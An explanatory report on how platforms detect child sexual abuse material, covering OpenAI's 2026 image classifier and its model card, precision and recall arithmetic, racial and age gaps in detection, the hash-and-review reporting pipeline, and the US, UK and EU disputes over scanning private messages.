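Newly generated images and newly taken photographs match nothing in a hash database. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, call new material the category most likely to show a child who is still being harmed. Much of it comes from sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's intimate images. They cite a Canadian survey of nearly 1,300 teenagers who had been sexually victimised online, in which 23% of cases involved threats to post, send or show real or AI-made images.

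### Training on abuse images, or on nudity and age

François and colleagues describe two ways to build a classifier for new material. A developer can train it directly on images confirmed as abusive by an organisation such as NCMEC, the US centre that receives abuse reports. Or the developer can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and flag images that seem to show a naked child.

The second method avoids training on material that is a crime to possess in most countries, but it misses abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. Both detectors also have to succeed, so if each correctly flags 90% of abusive images and their errors are independent, the combination catches 81%. A parent's picture of a baby in the bath could also trigger both detectors.

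Training a classifier directly on abusive images requires lawful access to them, which few organisations have. *CSAM Detection*, from the moderation company Hive, describes a classifier offered with the child-safety organisation Thorn. The software turns an image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and permanently deletes the original. The classifier then uses the embedding to return a confidence score between 0 and 1. This keeps Hive from storing illegal images, but it also means that Hive's staff can't review an image that the classifier got wrong.

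### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier for CSAM along with a model card, a document that explains how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is also a launch partner, and its free review software, Coop, connects to the classifier.

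The classifier scores an image's risk from its visual characteristics, and reviewers can use the scores to decide what to examine first, as Kumari explains in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Access is free, but organisations must apply for it and have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. They send each image as a separate request because the classifier's scores aren't among the moderation scores that developers can request with a generated answer.

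One output estimates whether the material is AI-generated. OpenAI says no other broadly available CSAM classifier has a specific signal for this. The signal could help investigators look first for real children in danger, but they might then take longer to reach a photograph wrongly marked as generated. A generated image can also have a real victim. Hundreds of British under-18s told the IWF's reporting service that the sexual imagery of themselves they were reporting was faked or manipulated. An operator can sensibly use the signal to decide which images to review first, but not which to report.

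### What a 48% cut in flagged images implies

OpenAI tested the classifier on a held-out set of labelled images and on images that users had uploaded. On the uploads, it estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also said that the images the classifier flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

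These claims agree with each other. If the number of abusive images found stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.48) = 1.92

The factor doesn't reveal the precision itself. Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images and the new one 520.

| Abusive images found by each tool | Precision, existing tool | Precision, new classifier | Harmless images flagged, existing and new |
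|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 980 and 500 |
| 200 | 20.0% | 38.5% | 800 and 320 |
| 500 | 50.0% | 96.2% | 500 and 20 |

All three rows fit OpenAI's claims, but reviewers' work would differ greatly between them. In the first row, they would still open 25 harmless images for every abusive one. The figures do limit how accurate the old tool could have been. The new classifier can't find more abusive images than it flags, so if both tools find the same number, at most 520 of the old tool's 1,000 flags were right, and roughly half or more were false alarms.

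Both tools could find the same number of abusive images and still have low recall. If each finds 200 of 250 abusive uploads, recall is 80%, but if each finds 200 of 2,000, it is 10%. Measuring recall on real uploads would require reviewing a sample of the images that neither tool flagged, and abuse is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. The held-out test therefore matters for recall, though its precision doesn't predict precision on live traffic.

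### Three partner tests that measure different things

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America gives one result from each.

| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision among the highest-scoring images |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
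| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one kind of material |

Precision across all flags is probably lower than 72%, because images with lower scores are more often harmless. Precision among the highest-scoring images could be above 72% if some of the other 28% were copies of known material. The result from invideo AI is lower, but it is based on bans rather than confirmed abusive images, and the companies have different users. SafetyKit's figure is reported without a false alarm rate, so a classifier that flagged most cartoons could match it.

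Countries differ on whether a sexual drawing of an imaginary child is illegal, so an operator needs to know whether a high score for a drawing means a probable crime or only a breach of the operator's own rules.

### Missed images by race and age

The most troubling result in the card is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed these images 2.5 to 4 times as often as those in the other groups.

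Chance is an unlikely explanation unless many of the images came from the same few cases. Even if the test had only 50 images tagged as Black, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and the smallest gap was 23. The cause is harder to identify. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tag can't separate an effect of skin tone from other effects, such as lighting or where the images came from. They also note that OpenAI depends on other organisations' data, and that a classifier trained on a different collection, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, would probably perform differently.

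Performance is also weaker on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video.

An operator can't easily correct for these gaps. Lowering the threshold for every image would catch more abuse of Black children but also send reviewers more harmless images. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require software that guesses race, which would make its own errors. François and colleagues suggest that a team that knows where a classifier is weak can build other safeguards or send those images to human reviewers. Hash matching is one such safeguard, since the classifier's racial gap doesn't affect whether a known image matches.

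Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. Their favourable view of the card deserves some caution because François, one of the five, works at ROOST. But whatever their interests, they are right that a company that publishes nothing can't be shown to do better.

### Thorn's and Google's classifiers

Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM existed in April 2026, according to François and colleagues. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms named in filings, testimony and transparency reports. Both accept images and videos. Google's service gives items a higher priority for review if they are more likely to be CSAM.

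Neither product had a published model card, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 61.3% or its 48% with an equivalent figure. François and colleagues say that an engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out whether it was trained on confirmed abuse material or combines nudity detection with age estimation. They blame the small market, whose few sellers have little reason to publish their tools' weaknesses.

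Neither Newsroom America nor Kumari identifies the "existing" tool in the 48% comparison. It could be Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was running on uploads in September 2025 to find possible new material, but it could equally be one of OpenAI's own models or a combination.

A fair comparison would run every classifier on the same images, but the law makes that difficult. The images can't leave the few organisations allowed to hold them, so developers would have to bring their models to those organisations. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurate CSAM detection tools are.

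### From an upload to a report

Operators use hashes and classifiers together. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* sets out the parts of such a system for developers, and they fit into a sequence:

1. The software checks each upload's perceptual hash against lists of known material. An operator needs both the hashing technology, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, and a list, such as NCMEC's or the IWF's.
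2. A classifier scores the images that didn't match.
3. Trained reviewers look at images with high scores and decide what they show.
4. The operator reports confirmed material to NCMEC or a local hotline, with details such as IP addresses and device identifiers that could help police find the suspect, and keeps a record.
5. The confirmed image's hash goes on a list, so the next copy will match at step 1.

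In an example with invented numbers, a million uploads include 150 copies of known abusive images and 50 new abusive images. Hash matching finds 140 of the copies. The classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, catches 48 of the remaining 60 and also flags about 500 harmless images. Reviewers open the roughly 550 flagged images and recognise 46 of the 48 as abusive. The operator reports 186 of the 200 abusive images, and hash matching should find future copies of the 46.

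Each step can fail in either direction.

| Step | How abuse gets through | How an innocent person is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash match | A cropped or mirrored copy doesn't match | A wrong entry or a forced collision flags a harmless image |
| Classifier | The image gets a low score | A family photograph gets a high score |
| Review | A reviewer takes a teenager for an adult | A reviewer takes a young-looking adult for a child |
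| Report | Police can't trace the suspect from the details given | Police receive a suspicion that nobody confirmed |
| New hash | Nobody adds the image, so copies need review again | A harmless image goes on the list |

A mistake in the last step does the most lasting damage, because the list then flags everyone who has a copy of the harmless image. Errors can also spread when companies share information. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which platforms exchange signals about suspected exploitation, so a wrong signal from one service could put a user under suspicion on another.

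The video company Runway checks all user-provided content against hash databases and with a CSAM classifier, manually reviews everything flagged, and made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. ROOST says a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers under-report or send none, often for lack of tools. If free software gives them those tools, the number of reports could rise without any increase in abuse.

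### Why a match is stronger evidence than a score

A hash match links an upload to a particular image that a trained person has already judged. Someone with legal access can compare the two images. If they are the same, the remaining doubt is whether the original judgement was right.

A classifier score measures how closely an image resembles the abusive examples from training. Unlike with a hash match, nobody has determined what the image shows until a reviewer opens it. Because abusive images are rare, an image that scores 0.9 can still be more likely harmless than not, and the reviewer can't check the score by comparing the image with a known one.

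A hash match and a classifier score therefore justify different actions. An operator might block a matched image at once and have a person confirm the match before reporting it. A high score justifies holding the image back and moving it up the review queue, but closing an account or calling the police on a score alone would treat an estimate as an established fact. OpenAI's new measures in ChatGPT similarly increase penalties in stages. When the system flags an attempt to find or create abusive material, it removes the conversation, points the user to specialist help and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and reports to the authorities. A wrongly flagged user loses access for a day, which is unpleasant but far less serious than being reported to the police.

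### The dispute over private messages

Most of this is uncontroversial when users upload pictures to a public site or an image generator, but people disagree about scanning private messages. Child-protection groups want it because offenders use private channels to trade images and threaten victims, and because each viewing of an abusive image harms the child in it again. If services can't scan, they depend on reports from children who may be too frightened to make them.

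Privacy groups object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. With end-to-end encryption, scanning also has to happen on the user's device, which raises the same objections as Apple's abandoned plan. Classifiers make the privacy objection stronger. If people send a billion private photographs a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones, strangers have to look at about 100,000 innocent and possibly intimate pictures every day. Limiting scanning to hash matching would avoid most of that but would miss every new image.

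Nudity blockers on teenagers' phones, which experts called for in the IWF's October 2026 news, could offer another approach. A blocker can stop a picture on the device without reporting it to anyone. It would protect some children from being pressured into sending images, but it wouldn't identify an offender.

The US, the UK and the EU have had different laws on whether companies must search for CSAM. US federal law as of 2025 required companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they knew of it, but not to search for it, so using hashing and classifiers was voluntary. Compulsory searches would raise a constitutional problem, because courts could treat the company as an agent of the government, which normally needs a warrant to search.

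The UK went further with the Online Safety Act 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, issued codes under the Act that took effect in March 2025 and call for hash matching on certain services, including high-risk file-sharing sites, but not in private messages. The Act also lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, even in private messages. The government said in 2023 that Ofcom would use this power only where technically feasible, which left the position of encrypted services uncertain.

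EU communications privacy rules would have prevented messaging services from scanning voluntarily, so in 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that covered both hash matching and classifiers for new material. It later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order scanning, but the member states' governments left compulsory scanning out of the negotiating position they agreed in November 2025.

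François and colleagues wrote on 2 April 2026, the day before the extended exemption was due to end, that a lack of transparency about how these tools work and fail had halted several child-safety programmes in the EU. Better documentation would let lawmakers estimate how many innocent people's pictures a given rule would expose, but only if it included a false positive rate measured on ordinary private photographs. It wouldn't settle whether private messages should be scanned at all, since many opponents would object even to a perfect classifier.
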